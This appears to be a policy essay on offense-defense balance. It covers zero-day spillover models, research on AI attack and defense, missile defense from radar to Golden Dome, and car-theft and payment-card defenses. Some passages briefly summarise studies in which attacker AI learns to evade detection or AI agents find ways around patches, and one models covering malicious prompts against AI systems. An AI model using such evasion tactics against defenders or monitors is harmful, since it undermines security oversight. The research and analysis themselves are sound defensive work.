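E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose P is one half and Q is 1. Ten missiles against 20 interceptors produce 2.5 hits, and 20 missiles against 40 interceptors produce 5. In this formula, doubling both sides always doubles the damage, however large they grow. Saturation would require something like a wall of interceptors around the ship that no missile could pass through. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the interceptors would get in each other's way or destroy each other first, and a ship can carry only so many.

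That is bad for a navy in an arms race, but the navy still has reason to buy interceptors. If the attacker stays at ten missiles, going from 20 interceptors to 40 cuts the expected hits from 2.5 to about 0.6.

Defensive drones would play the role of interceptors against a drone swarm, but unlike interceptors, they could hover in a fixed area, coordinate closely and take on several attackers one after another, so they might be able to fill the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible, though far from certain, that large enough swarms would eventually favor the defender. They also note that guns or other weapons may matter more than counter-swarms.

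### Spillover and unfixed flaws

Raising D alone is hard because defensive work can also help attackers, an effect called dual-use spillover. For example, attackers may use a tool that defenders publish, or study a patch to learn where the flaw was. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula leaves this out. The extension below uses invented numbers for illustration and is not part of their model.

Let each extra unit of defense also give the attacker s units of effort, and let p be the share of the flaws found by defenders that somebody actually fixes. S now counts every flaw the attacker can use, including those that defenders know about but have not fixed. (Strictly speaking, those are no longer zero-days.) Before the new program, the attacker expects:

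S₀ = A × (N − pD) / N

A program that adds Δ units of defense also adds sΔ units to the attacker's effort:

S₁ = (A + sΔ) × (N − p(D + Δ)) / N

The program helps only if S₁ is smaller than S₀. Multiplying out both expressions and removing the terms they share leaves the condition sΔ × (N − p(D + Δ)) < pAΔ. Dividing both sides by Δ and by the bracket gives the level of spillover at which the program stops helping:

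s = pA / (N − p(D + Δ))

If a system has 100 flaws, the attacker and defender each have 20 units, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the attacker can expect to find 16 usable flaws. Adding 20 units of defense lowers that number to 12 if there is no spillover. If s is 1/3, the attacker gains 6.7 units and the number returns to 16, so any more spillover makes the program harmful. If the defender starts with 60 units instead, the break-even value of s rises to 1. A well-defended system can tolerate more spillover because the defender has already fixed most of the flaws that the spillover helps the attacker find.

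The limits are much lower when defenders fix few of the flaws they find. If they fix one in ten, the first limit falls from 1/3 to about 0.02, and it is still about 0.02 if they start from 60 units. A defender who finds almost every flaw but fixes few of them is far from saturation. Paying for repairs can then be better than paying for more searching. Doubling the search from 20 to 40 units leaves the attacker with 19.2 usable flaws, whereas fixing half of the flaws already found, instead of a tenth, leaves 18.

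The spillover limit is also the cost-exchange ratio, measured in effort rather than dollars. An attacker can cancel 20 units of defense by adding 6.7 units of offense, and the outcome is the same whether those units come from its own effort or spill over from the defender's work.

The limit is proportional to A, so spillover is most dangerous when attackers can do little on their own. If A is 5 instead of 20, the limit for the same program falls from 1/3 to about 0.08. The limit also depends on the size of the program. It is only 0.25 for the first unit of new defense, because fewer flaws have been fixed at that stage. A program with spillover of 0.3 therefore makes things worse until it has added about 13 units, and only then does net good. A funder who expects spillover of that size should start the program only if they plan to finish it.

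### When new flaws keep appearing

The zero-day formula assumes a fixed stock of flaws, unrelated discoveries and a single round of investment. Garfinkel and Dafoe loosen some of their assumptions in an appendix and report that the basic pattern still holds when effort has diminishing returns and the two sides' discoveries overlap. But they expect defenders to win in the long run only if defenders can find flaws faster than new ones appear. Murphy and Stone point out that systems rarely stay the same, since companies add features and suppliers change their code, and that even a repair can create a new flaw.

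*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves that a defender can eventually cover all of a fixed set of N attacks on an AI system, such as malicious prompts, with probability 1. The proof assumes that testers have at least some fixed chance ε of finding each remaining attack in every round, and that repairs work and last. The chance that any attacks remain after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)^t. With ε at 5 percent, about 150 rounds are enough to be 95 percent sure of covering 100 attacks, and about 200 rounds are enough for 1,000. So a low chance of finding each attack is a bigger obstacle than a large number of attacks.

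If the set of possible attacks keeps growing, for example because a model accepts longer and longer inputs, the guarantee is weaker. The defender eventually covers any particular attack, but at every moment some attack may still be open, and one is enough for a persistent intruder.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws as a queue. New flaws keep arriving, defenders find each one after a random delay, and discovered flaws wait for patches. Attackers gather around each open flaw and draw in others. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the group of attackers grows more slowly than defenders discover flaws, and also more slowly than defenders can patch them after allowing for new arrivals.

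In Cosandal and colleagues' example, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, compared with 0.25 for discovery and 0.20 for patching, and they exploit the average flaw 34 times before a patch arrives. The researchers then double the capabilities of both sides. Discovery rises to 0.50, but the attackers' growth rises to 0.55. A few flaws now go undiscovered for so long, and attract so many attackers, that the average number of exploits becomes infinite, even though attackers do not exploit every flaw endlessly.

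This result about equal progress depends on which rates grow. Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers gather, but hold constant the rates at which attackers finish and leave and at which new flaws arrive. If those two rates also double, their formula again gives an average of 34 exploits, because everything happens twice as fast. For the same reason, *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds that a fourfold speed-up of new flaws, attacks and defenses leaves the long-run distribution of open flaws unchanged. These choices matter much less when only defenders improve. Doubling only the defenders' rates in Cosandal and colleagues' example cuts the average from 34 exploits to about 0.9.

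### When both sides find the same flaws

The defender benefits when both sides find the same flaws. In the example with 100 flaws and 20 units of effort on each side, the attacker is left with 16 zero-days if both sides search at random, but none if they find the same 20 flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that automated tools might produce more overlap than people searching in their own ways, and there is now some evidence on this.

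*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten inexpensive AI models could rediscover 95 real flaws. All ten models found 21 of the flaws, and all ten missed another 11. If their discoveries had been independent, each of those groups would probably have been empty. Most of the flaws that every model found were in web applications written in JavaScript or PHP, while most that every model missed were in C, a language common in basic infrastructure software. The overlap was still far from complete, since one pass by each of four leading models together found slightly more flaws than four passes by the best one.

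The test may overstate the overlap in practice. The researchers work for AISLE, a security company whose own AI system had found all 95 flaws, and they told the models which files to examine. Overlap also seems smaller for harder flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reports an attempt to rediscover six flaws linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, again with the right files supplied. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few for a precise estimate, but both results suggest that a defender with a cheap model can remove the easy flaws and may still miss many that an attacker with a better model could find.

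### After the first round

Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge that their general model has only one round. They guessed that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, but had not explored this in depth. More recent work gives reasons to doubt that guess, especially because a repair may not fix a problem permanently.

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents attacked and defended the same software over repeated rounds. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one case, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and found a way around it. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they are not independent trials, but p in the spillover formula should clearly count only patches that hold.

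*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race with many rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, either independently or by comparing the patched software with the old version, and build a working exploit. In this model, giving both sides the same better AI model does not help the defender and can hurt, but giving it to the defender first does help. The paper takes its estimates of AI capabilities from a panel of language models, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. It is easier to believe that a head start helps the defender, because the side with more steps to complete gains more from one.

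Attackers may also respond to defensive spending by spending more themselves, so a funder can't assume that A will stay the same. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, uses a contest success function in which the attacker's AI strengthens attacks and also wears down the defender's AI, for instance by learning to evade detection. The more defense there is, the more the attacker gains from wearing it down. In the middle range of Bono's model, extra defense therefore makes the attacker invest more at first, and less once defenses are strong. In the example with 100 flaws, an attacker has to raise its effort by a third to offset a doubling of defense, and a smaller increase cancels only part of the benefit.

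Bono also suggests that a company can defend many systems by using a warning from any one of them to help protect all the others. The number of systems then no longer puts the company at a disadvantage. If the company instead splits a fixed capacity to process warnings among its systems, the protection for each one shrinks toward zero as their number grows. Bono expects companies to share too few warnings with each other, because most of the benefit goes to others.

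How long a defense lasts depends partly on its type. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models an arms race in which removing an AI agent's ability to take a catastrophic action works against every future attacker, however capable. In the same model, detection loses value as attackers improve, so the defender has to keep paying to restore it. A one-time grant can therefore pay for removing a dangerous ability, but detection needs continued funding that keeps pace with attackers.

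## Air and missile defense against other states

In the early 1930s, many British leaders thought spending on air defense was nearly futile. Stanley Baldwin, then a senior minister, told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through." Fighter pilots had to find bombers by patrolling a vast amount of sky, and no country could afford enough patrols. By 1940, British fighters were regularly intercepting German raids, thanks to radar and a new organization for using it.

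### Radar and the people who used it

In February 1935, Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins showed that an aircraft reflects enough radio energy for a receiver on the ground to detect it. When war began in September 1939, Britain had about twenty radar stations along its south and east coasts. They gave rough readings of a raid's distance, direction and height. They faced the sea, so they couldn't follow a raid inland.

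The Royal Air Force started working out how to use such readings before most of the stations existed. In trials at Biggin Hill from 1936, controllers practiced guiding fighters toward aircraft whose positions they knew only roughly. Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, built a reporting network on this work. Radar operators telephoned a central filter room, where staff compared overlapping reports and identified friendly aircraft. Volunteer observers tracked raids once they crossed the coast. Controllers followed the reports on map tables and directed the pilots by radio. Fighters could stay on the ground until there was something to intercept, so a few hundred could do the work of a much larger force.

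Radar was far less useful without such a network. On December 7, 1941, two American operators in Hawaii detected the Japanese aircraft heading for Pearl Harbor about fifty minutes before the attack. They telephoned the information center, where an inexperienced officer assumed the planes were American bombers and told the operators not to worry.

Germany's air force adapted to Britain's defenses. It bombed some radar stations in August 1940 but soon stopped, and it moved most of its bombing to the night, when British fighters could seldom find their targets until airborne radar improved in 1941. The night raids killed tens of thousands of civilians. Britain's defenses denied Germany the control of the air it needed for an invasion, but they partly shifted the bombing of cities to the night rather than stopping it.

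Dowding's system also didn't have to be perfect. An air force that loses 10 percent of its bombers on every raid has about 35 percent left after ten raids (0.9^10), unless it can replace them. At the same loss rate, nine in ten bombers carrying nuclear weapons would reach their targets on the first day. The basic steps of detecting an attack and guiding interceptors have changed little since Dowding's time, according to IGC Publishing's *Some Thoughts Concerning Golden Dome* (2025), but a defense against nuclear missiles can tolerate far fewer failures.

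### Nitze's criteria

In February 1985, Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, proposed that a missile defense should have to work, survive an attack on itself, and be cost-effective at the margin. The last criterion requires a cost-exchange ratio above one. If the ratio is lower, a rival can add weapons for less than the defender spends to stop them, and the defender would lose an arms race even if every interceptor worked.

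Decoys make this criterion hard to meet. A long-range missile releases its warheads above the atmosphere, where there is almost no air to slow light objects, so a decoy balloon can follow the same path as a heavy warhead. Two MIT researchers argue in *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (Defense One, 2026) that decoys make interception in this middle part of the flight highly unlikely, wherever the interceptors are based.

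Take the same numbers as in the warship example, with ten incoming warheads and 20 interceptors that each have a one-in-two chance of hitting. The defender assigns the same number of interceptors to every object, because it can't tell warheads from decoys. Interceptors cost $50 million each, decoys $1 million and extra warheads $20 million. (These prices are invented.)

| Change | Interceptors | Incoming objects | Warheads that get through, on average |
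|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 10 warheads | 2.5 |
| Defender spends $1 billion | 40 | 10 warheads | 0.6 |
| Attacker then spends $10 million on decoys | 40 | 10 warheads and 10 decoys | 2.5 |
| Attacker instead spends $100 million on warheads | 40 | 15 warheads | 2.4 |

The attacker can cancel each extra dollar of defense by spending one cent on decoys, or nearly cancel it by spending ten cents on warheads. A sensor that could distinguish decoys from warheads would make the decoys worthless, so it might be a much better purchase than more interceptors, although the attacker could still add warheads.

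### Multiple warheads and the ABM Treaty

The United States worked on a series of anti-missile systems from the 1950s, and in the 1960s the Soviet Union began to install interceptors around Moscow. American planners also wrongly feared that a large Soviet network of anti-aircraft missiles was a nationwide missile defense. One American response was to put several warheads on each missile and aim them at different targets. The Minuteman III, which entered service in 1970, carried three. The Soviet Union did the same within a few years, and the number of American strategic warheads more than doubled during the 1970s.

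Missile defense was only one motive for multiple warheads, which also let each missile threaten more targets. But the United States was responding partly to how Soviet defenses might develop, and both countries kept their multiple warheads after agreeing to restrict the defenses.

Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, argued in 1967 that each side would offset the other's defenses with more offensive weapons, leaving both poorer and no safer. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, at first rejected limiting weapons that protected people while leaving those that killed them. But in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors per site. They cut this to one site each in 1974. The treaty's reasoning was that if neither side could build a nationwide defense, neither would need a larger arsenal to be sure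 it could retaliate.

The treaty helped both sides avoid a costly contest between interceptors and warheads, but the arms race continued and warhead numbers kept rising for years. The one American site, in North Dakota, became fully operational in 1975 and shut down within months. *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026) lists eight American anti-missile efforts since the 1950s and notes that the country never fully deployed most of them.

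### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, hoping to make nuclear missiles obsolete. The program never fielded a defense against Soviet missiles. It cost $30 billion before it was terminated, according to Defense Daily's *The Golden Dome*, and some of its technology went into later systems.

Its best-known late design, Brilliant Pebbles, was meant to avoid the decoy problem. Small satellites would ram missiles while their engines were still burning, before they could release warheads or decoys. But satellites in low orbit keep moving around the Earth, so at any given moment most are too far from a launch site to intercept a missile in time. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) shows that the number of satellites needed depends heavily on how long an enemy missile's engines burn.

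In 1990 Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller claimed that Brilliant Pebbles would be cost-effective at the margin. They assumed interceptors would have about 600 seconds from the launch of a Soviet SS-18 missile to the end of its warhead release. Stein and colleagues estimate that the SS-18's engines burned for about 245 to 264 seconds, and that the missile would have released most of its warheads by 360 seconds after launch. The Topol, a smaller, solid-fuel Soviet missile, burned for 186 seconds.

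Canavan and Teller's estimate depended on the enemy keeping its slow-burning missiles. If detecting a launch and releasing an interceptor takes 30 seconds, the interceptor has 570 seconds to reach its target under their assumption, but only 156 seconds against a Topol. Its range is proportional to that time, and the area it covers is proportional to the square of its range. The defender would therefore need roughly (570/156)², or 13, times as many satellites. This calculation ignores the size of the launch area, which the full model includes. The physicist Richard Garwin pointed out in 1990 that the Soviets could build missiles that burned for only 100 seconds if they accepted a smaller payload. By the same arithmetic, that would raise the multiple from 13 to about 66.

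Supporters credit the initiative with pushing Moscow toward diplomacy, but the evidence is mixed. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, talks on very deep nuclear cuts broke down over Mikhail Gorbachev's demand that the United States confine the program to the laboratory. He later agreed to negotiate a treaty on intermediate-range missiles without that condition, and the two sides signed it in 1987.

### Golden Dome

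In January 2025, President Trump revived the idea of interceptors in orbit with an executive order for a defense against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The program is now called Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system broadly consistent with the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The two figures may be for different systems, because the Pentagon would not release its design and the budget office had to price a hypothetical one.

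Most of the $1.2 trillion is for 7,800 orbiting interceptors, which would cost $743 billion and could engage ten missiles at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Each satellite lasts about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for two decades takes roughly 30,000 satellites. The $743 billion works out to about $74 billion for each missile the system can engage at once. If an enemy could add a missile for $500 million, it would spend less than a cent for every dollar the defender spent on the capacity to engage that missile.

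The United States might still tolerate such an unfavorable ratio against a very poor enemy. Its economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, so $500 million is a heavier burden for North Korea than $74 billion is for the United States. Russia and China can afford many more missiles, and the budget office says their existing forces could already overwhelm the system it priced.

The Pentagon has since described a narrower goal. In September 2026, Guetlein said the program was prioritizing attacks by "rogue" states and surprise attacks on the country's leadership. The first stage is due by 2028 and the second by 2035. The Cipher Brief's *Costly Illusion of Golden Dome* reports that he has told Congress the Pentagon will not produce space-based interceptors to hit missiles early in flight unless they are affordable and scalable. Congress has provided nearly $25 billion. In November,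 Senate appropriators proposed another $9.4 billion and demanded an independent cost estimate, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

Russia and China object to the plan. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, said in August 2026 that Golden Dome includes offensive strike capabilities, according to RIA Novosti's *Гатилов усомнился в оборонительном характере "Золотого купола"* (2026). His claim has some basis, because the executive order also calls for ways to defeat missiles before launch. China says interceptors in orbit would upset the strategic balance and turn space into a war zone, as Space4Peace's *Star Wars redux* reports.

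Russia and China both have an interest in discouraging American defenses, so their actions are better evidence than their complaints. In 2018 Vladimir Putin announced new nuclear delivery systems and presented them as a response to the 2002 American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) predicts that Golden Dome will prompt more responses of this kind. Russia could quickly put more warheads on its existing missiles, and the New START treaty's limits on its arsenal lapsed in February 2026. China is also reportedly expanding its arsenal, but it began well before Golden Dome, so the program can't be the original cause.

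### How a shield can encourage a first strike

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. Suppose a country has 400 warheads and its rival has a defense that can stop 30 of them. If the country strikes first with everything, 370 get through, and the defense makes little difference. If the rival strikes first and destroys 90 percent of the warheads, 40 remain, and the defense reduces the retaliation to ten. The defense is therefore worth much more to the rival if it attacks first. This creates a severe form of the security dilemma, because the country has reason to worry even if the rival has no plan to attack.

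The threatened country could restore its ability to retaliate by building more warheads. But if a first strike would destroy nine in ten, the country would have to build 300 more for 30 of them to survive. It may be cheaper to hide its missiles better, or to prepare to launch them as soon as radar shows an attack, though preparing to launch that quickly makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

Interceptors in orbit also add time pressure. Stein and colleagues consider a design that releases interceptors within 15 seconds of a launch. This would leave practically no time for a human decision, so the system could attack a peaceful space rocket. Lamb and Grego argue that such defenses would make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes.

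The main reply is that a limited defense against a weak attacker avoids most of these problems. *Missile Defense Reimagined*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, argues that Golden Dome could offer some protection against rogue states and reassure allies, but could destabilize relations with major powers unless the United States shows restraint. General Chance Saltzman of the Space Force makes a moral case much like Kosygin's, that a government is responsible for protecting its citizens from emerging threats.

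A rival has to believe that the limits will last, though. The ABM Treaty made them believable by capping the number of interceptors and sites. Without a treaty, the United States built a small ground-based system against North Korea and Iran. Its 44 interceptors could not have stopped the more than 1,000 warheads Russia had deployed, yet Putin cited American missile defense when he announced his new weapons. He may have wanted them anyway, but the system's small size didn't reassure him.

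Geography can also make a limited defense against North Korea look like a defense against China. Designers can use fewer satellites if they don't cover high latitudes, which would exclude many Russian missile bases. But China's large new silo fields are at about the same latitudes as North Korea, so interceptors that cover North Korea also pass over the silo fields. They could engage only a few Chinese missiles at once, but that could matter to a Chinese planner estimating how many missiles would survive a first strike.

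### Iron Dome and rockets that miss

The case for limited defense is stronger when the attacker has no nuclear deterrent to protect. Israel's Iron Dome, which entered service in 2011, defends mainly against short-range rockets from groups such as Hamas. Its radar tracks each rocket and its computer predicts where the rocket will land, so the crew can let it fall if it is headed for an empty field.

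During eight days of fighting in November 2012, militants in Gaza fired about 1,500 rockets, by the Israeli military's count. Iron Dome intercepted about 420 and some 60 landed in built-up areas, while most of the others fell in open ground or failed. The defender therefore had to deal with only about a third of the rockets. (Some outside analysts thought that the true interception rate was much lower.)

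An Iron Dome interceptor costs tens of thousands of dollars, while a simple rocket may cost less than a thousand, so the cost-exchange ratio on hardware alone strongly favors the attacker. Israel still buys interceptors because it is far richer than its attackers, can ignore rockets that will miss, and values the lives and buildings it saves more than the interceptors. Nitze's third criterion is a good guide for an arms race between equals, but it is too strict for a rich defender facing a poor attacker.

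Even so, Hamas got around the defense on October 7, 2023, by sending gunmen through the border fence while it fired thousands of rockets. The attack killed about 1,200 people, most of them shot or otherwise killed by the gunmen.

A high interception rate against conventional weapons is also weak evidence that Golden Dome would work. Israeli defenses reportedly stopped about 85 percent of the ballistic missiles and drones that Iran launched in June 2025. Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?* credits this to Iron Dome, although Israel has other systems for long-range missiles. Physicist David Wright told the magazine that he doubts Golden Dome would do as well. Even if it did, about 15 of every 100 nuclear warheads would get through. In *Golden Dome*, Lamb and Grego (2025) report that the United States has spent almost $500 billion on missile defense over 70 years without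 showing that it can stop even one warhead under the conditions of a real nuclear attack.

### Which lessons apply to AI

Dowding's experience applies fairly directly to AI tools for defenders. An AI model that detects an intrusion in seconds is of little use if the alert reaches somebody who can't act on it, as happened in Hawaii. Funders should test the whole chain from warning to response, preferably before buying the expensive part. They should also expect capable attackers to prepare for the defense they think is coming, as Soviet and American planners did. Designs should be tested against attackers who have prepared in this way.

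The cost-exchange ratio is also worth calculating, but it may be very different for software. A missile interceptor works once, whereas a company can copy a patch onto a million machines for little more than the cost of testing and distributing it. Vaccines fall in between, since each person needs a dose.

Partial success also helps more in most AI-enabled conflicts than in a nuclear one. A bank that stops 85 percent of equally costly frauds avoids 85 percent of the losses. An engineered pandemic is more like nuclear war, because a single release could be enough to start it, but the disease still has to keep spreading. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, measures that prevent more than two-thirds of those infections will make the outbreak shrink.

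Of the lessons from missile defense, the danger of provoking a rival applies least to other kinds of defense. A hospital that fixes its software doesn't weaken any country's ability to retaliate, and criminal gangs have no nuclear deterrent to protect. But states could use AI to track another country's mobile missile launchers or submarines, and to direct interceptors at any missiles that survived a first strike. A government might fund that work to protect its own cities, but a nuclear rival would have good reason to see it as a threat.

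## Car locks and payment cards against criminals

Thieves test car locks every night, which gives researchers evidence they lack for missile shields in a nuclear war. In 1995 thieves stole about one in every 200 cars in the Netherlands, and the national vehicle registry recorded the model and age of each stolen car. Economists can use such records to measure whether a defense reduced theft or only shifted it to other cars.

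### The engine immobilizer

Car thieves used to start engines by hot-wiring them, which means joining the ignition wires without a key. An electronic engine immobilizer prevents this by cutting the circuits that feed the ignition or the fuel pump unless the car receives the right code from a chip in the key. In November 1995 the European Union ordered manufacturers to put an immobilizer in every new passenger car from October 1998. Many started early, and the share of new Dutch cars with the device rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent in 1998.

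*The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) compared cars of the same model from the years before and after immobilizers became standard. It followed 24 models from 1995 to 2008 and adjusted for the car's age and for nationwide changes in theft from year to year. Comparing all protected cars with all unprotected ones would be misleading, because protected cars are newer and a car's age affects its risk of theft. The rule gave immobilizers to careless and careful owners alike, so the result can't simply reflect cautious people buying better locks.

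They measured displacement by looking at thefts of cars without immobilizers. If thieves turn to older Volkswagen Golfs because new ones are hard to steal, theft of older Golfs should rise once the protected version is on the road. Across the models they could check, theft of older cars rose by roughly a quarter. They found no sign of a shift to motorcycles, but did not look at other crimes.

The final version of the study, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), estimates that car theft fell by 40 percent after allowing for displacement. Manufacturers had to fit immobilisers to 34 cars, at €50 each, to prevent one theft, for a total of €1,700. By a British estimate, a vehicle theft costs society about €6,600.

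An immobilizer was worth buying even if thieves learned to defeat it during the car's life. At a theft rate of 0.5 percent a year, a device that reduces theft by 40 percent prevents 0.002 thefts per car per year, worth about €13. A €50 immobilizer therefore pays for itself in about four years, and thieves took about ten years to find a good way to disable it.

The 40 percent is best read as the effect once nearly every car has an immobilizer. Converted from logarithms to percentages, the 2013 draft's estimates imply that the risk of theft fell by 37 percent for protected cars and rose by 30 percent for unprotected ones. If half the cars on the road have the device, total theft falls by only about 4 percent. At 90 percent coverage, it falls by 30 percent. The estimated rise for unprotected cars is imprecise, and the true figure could be close to zero. The first people to get a defense may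 therefore gain mostly at the expense of those without it, which is a reason to reach full coverage quickly.

Theft fell about twice as much for city and economy cars as for larger ones, and the estimated effect for executive cars was too small to distinguish from zero. Police investigators say this is because people who stole small cars usually wanted a joyride or a way home after a night out, and were easy to deter. Professional thieves could still steal the key from the owner's house or haul the car away on a flatbed truck.

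Researchers disagree about how much of the decline in car theft is due to immobilizers. Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, credits them with all of an 80 percent fall in the US theft rate between 1990 and 2020. His best evidence comes from a group of models that General Motors began fitting with early immobilizers in 1986. Thefts of new cars in this group fell from 9.5 per 1,000 a year in 1983–88 to 2.1 in 1992–95, while the rate for similar models without immobilizers fell only from 4.5 to 4.3. The UK government's *Reducing criminal opportunity* attributes only 25 to 50 percent of Britain's fall in car theft up to 2013 to immobilizers.

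Farrell's comparison is convincing for those models but harder to extend to a whole country, since only about a third of American cars had immobilizers by 2010. He replies that manufacturers protected the most frequently stolen models first. He also criticizes the Dutch study, fairly, for measuring displacement while unprotected cars were still plentiful.

General Motors did not have to install an anti-theft device. A 1984 law required manufacturers to mark the parts of often-stolen models with identifying numbers, but exempted models that had an effective anti-theft device. The exemption proved more useful than the marking, which did little, partly because professional thieves learned to remove the numbers.

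### Hyundai and Kia

The United States still doesn't require immobilizers in all new cars, and Hyundai and Kia were slow to install them. Immobilizers were standard on 26 percent of the two companies' 2015 models and on 96 percent of other manufacturers', according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), which analyzes insurance claims.

Until 2020, owners of these cars filed theft claims at about the national rate of under three per 1,000 insured cars a year. The cars were just as easy to steal then, but far fewer people knew how before videos showing the method spread on social media. Claims for the most vulnerable cars then peaked at more than 37 per 1,000, while the rate across all manufacturers stayed below three.

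In February 2023 the companies began offering a software upgrade that stops the engine from starting without the key if the driver locked the doors with the key fob. Upgraded cars had 46 percent fewer theft claims than eligible cars without the upgrade. They also had 50 percent more vandalism claims, possibly because thieves damaged the cars before finding that they couldn't start them. This comparison is weaker than the Dutch one, because owners who visit a dealer for the upgrade may also park more carefully.

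The bigger problem was that only 41 percent of eligible Hyundais had the upgrade by December 2024, almost two years after its launch. According to Jalopnik's *Are Immobilizers Effective At Preventing Car Thefts?*, a legal settlement now requires both companies to make immobilizers standard.

### How thieves caught up

Thieves had also learned to defeat an earlier mandatory device, the ignition lock. American cars had to have one from the end of the 1960s, and vehicle theft fell by about a third in the 1970s. By the mid-1980s, thieves were routinely forcing the locks with a large screwdriver, and theft was rising again.

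Immobilizers stayed effective for longer, but keyless entry gave thieves a new way to steal cars. A thief stands near the front door with a device that relays the signal from a key inside the house to the car, which then unlocks and starts. In England and Wales, thieves used electronic tools in 58 percent of vehicle thefts in the year to April 2024, up from 40 percent the year before, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Car Theft Crisis Pits Manufacturers Against High-Tech Gangs* (2025). Glantz, Williams and Greig report in *Organised Vehicle Theft in the UK* that British vehicle theft fell for 20 years up to 2013 and then rose by 75 percent in a decade. Australia made immobilizers compulsory in 2001, but Victoria Police's *800 key cloning devices seized as police confront escalating car theft* (2026) estimates that thieves in Victoria now use key-cloning devices to steal more than 10,000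 vehicles a year.

Even so, by Farrell's figures, the theft rate in England and Wales in 2023 was still 86 percent below its 1992 peak. Most of the amateurs have not come back. The Sun (Malaysia) reports that a modern theft device often costs more than £20,000. A gang that steals 200 cars with a £20,000 device spends £100 per car, but a teenager who wants a ride home can't afford the device. An insurance-industry researcher quoted in Business Motoring's *Thatcham Research uncovers global routes fuelling UK vehicle theft crisis* says that casual theft "has all but disappeared" and that well-funded gangs have taken its place.

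Carmakers have responded with keys that stop transmitting when nobody is using them. Under Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026, it is a crime to make, possess or supply keyless theft devices without a legitimate purpose, according to NVCRP's *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft*. Until then, prosecutors had to prove that the device's owner intended to steal a vehicle, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025).

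### Defenses that thieves cannot see

Lojack is a radio transmitter that an owner hides in a car so the police can trace the car if it is stolen. Nothing on the outside of the car shows that the transmitter is there, so it doesn't make a thief less likely to choose that car. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, pointed out that any fall in theft caused by Lojack must therefore protect everyone in the area, whether or not they own one.

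NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports that auto theft fell sharply where Lojack was available, while other crime hardly changed. It reports that theft had fallen since Lojack's introduction by 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Some of those declines may have had other causes.

Transmitters can worry professional thieves even when few cars have them. If 2 percent of cars have one and a gang steals 100 cars at random, there is an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98^100) that at least one stolen car has a transmitter. The police can then track that car to the garage where the gang keeps the rest.

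Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas an additional Lojack, a hidden tracker for stolen cars, brought society benefits worth fifteen times its cost, but that the buyer received less than a tenth of them. Too few people will buy such a defense unless somebody subsidizes it. Visible precautions have the opposite problem. A deadbolt may send the burglar next door, so it can be worth more to its owner than to the neighborhood.

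Lojack protects everyone only if thieves can't guess which cars have it. When Ford installed it in every new car of certain models in some Mexican states, thieves could learn which cars to avoid. Theft of those models fell there but rose in neighboring states outside the program.

Immobilizers are somewhere in between. A thief can't see one, but can often guess whether a car has one from its age, which shows in its shape or, in the Netherlands, its license plate. Van Ours and Vollaard found relatively little theft among the last cars built without immobilizers, perhaps because they looked so much like cars that had them.

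### Chip cards

British payment cards once relied on a magnetic strip whose data never changed. A criminal who copied the strip, for instance with a reader hidden in a cash machine, had a working duplicate. A chip contains a secret key that never leaves the card. For each purchase, the shop's terminal sends the chip the amount and an unpredictable number, and the chip uses its key to turn them into a one-time code. The bank checks the code with a matching key, and a thief who records the code can't use it for another purchase.

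Britain began switching to chip cards with PINs in 2003. The pressure on shops came from the card networks, not from a law. From January 2005, a shop that hadn't installed a chip terminal generally had to bear the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit card there. The industry's own figures show how losses on British cards changed, in millions of pounds:

| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2008 | 2011 | 2018 |
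|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 170 | 36 | 16 |
| Online, phone and mail order | 151 | 328 | 221 | 506 |
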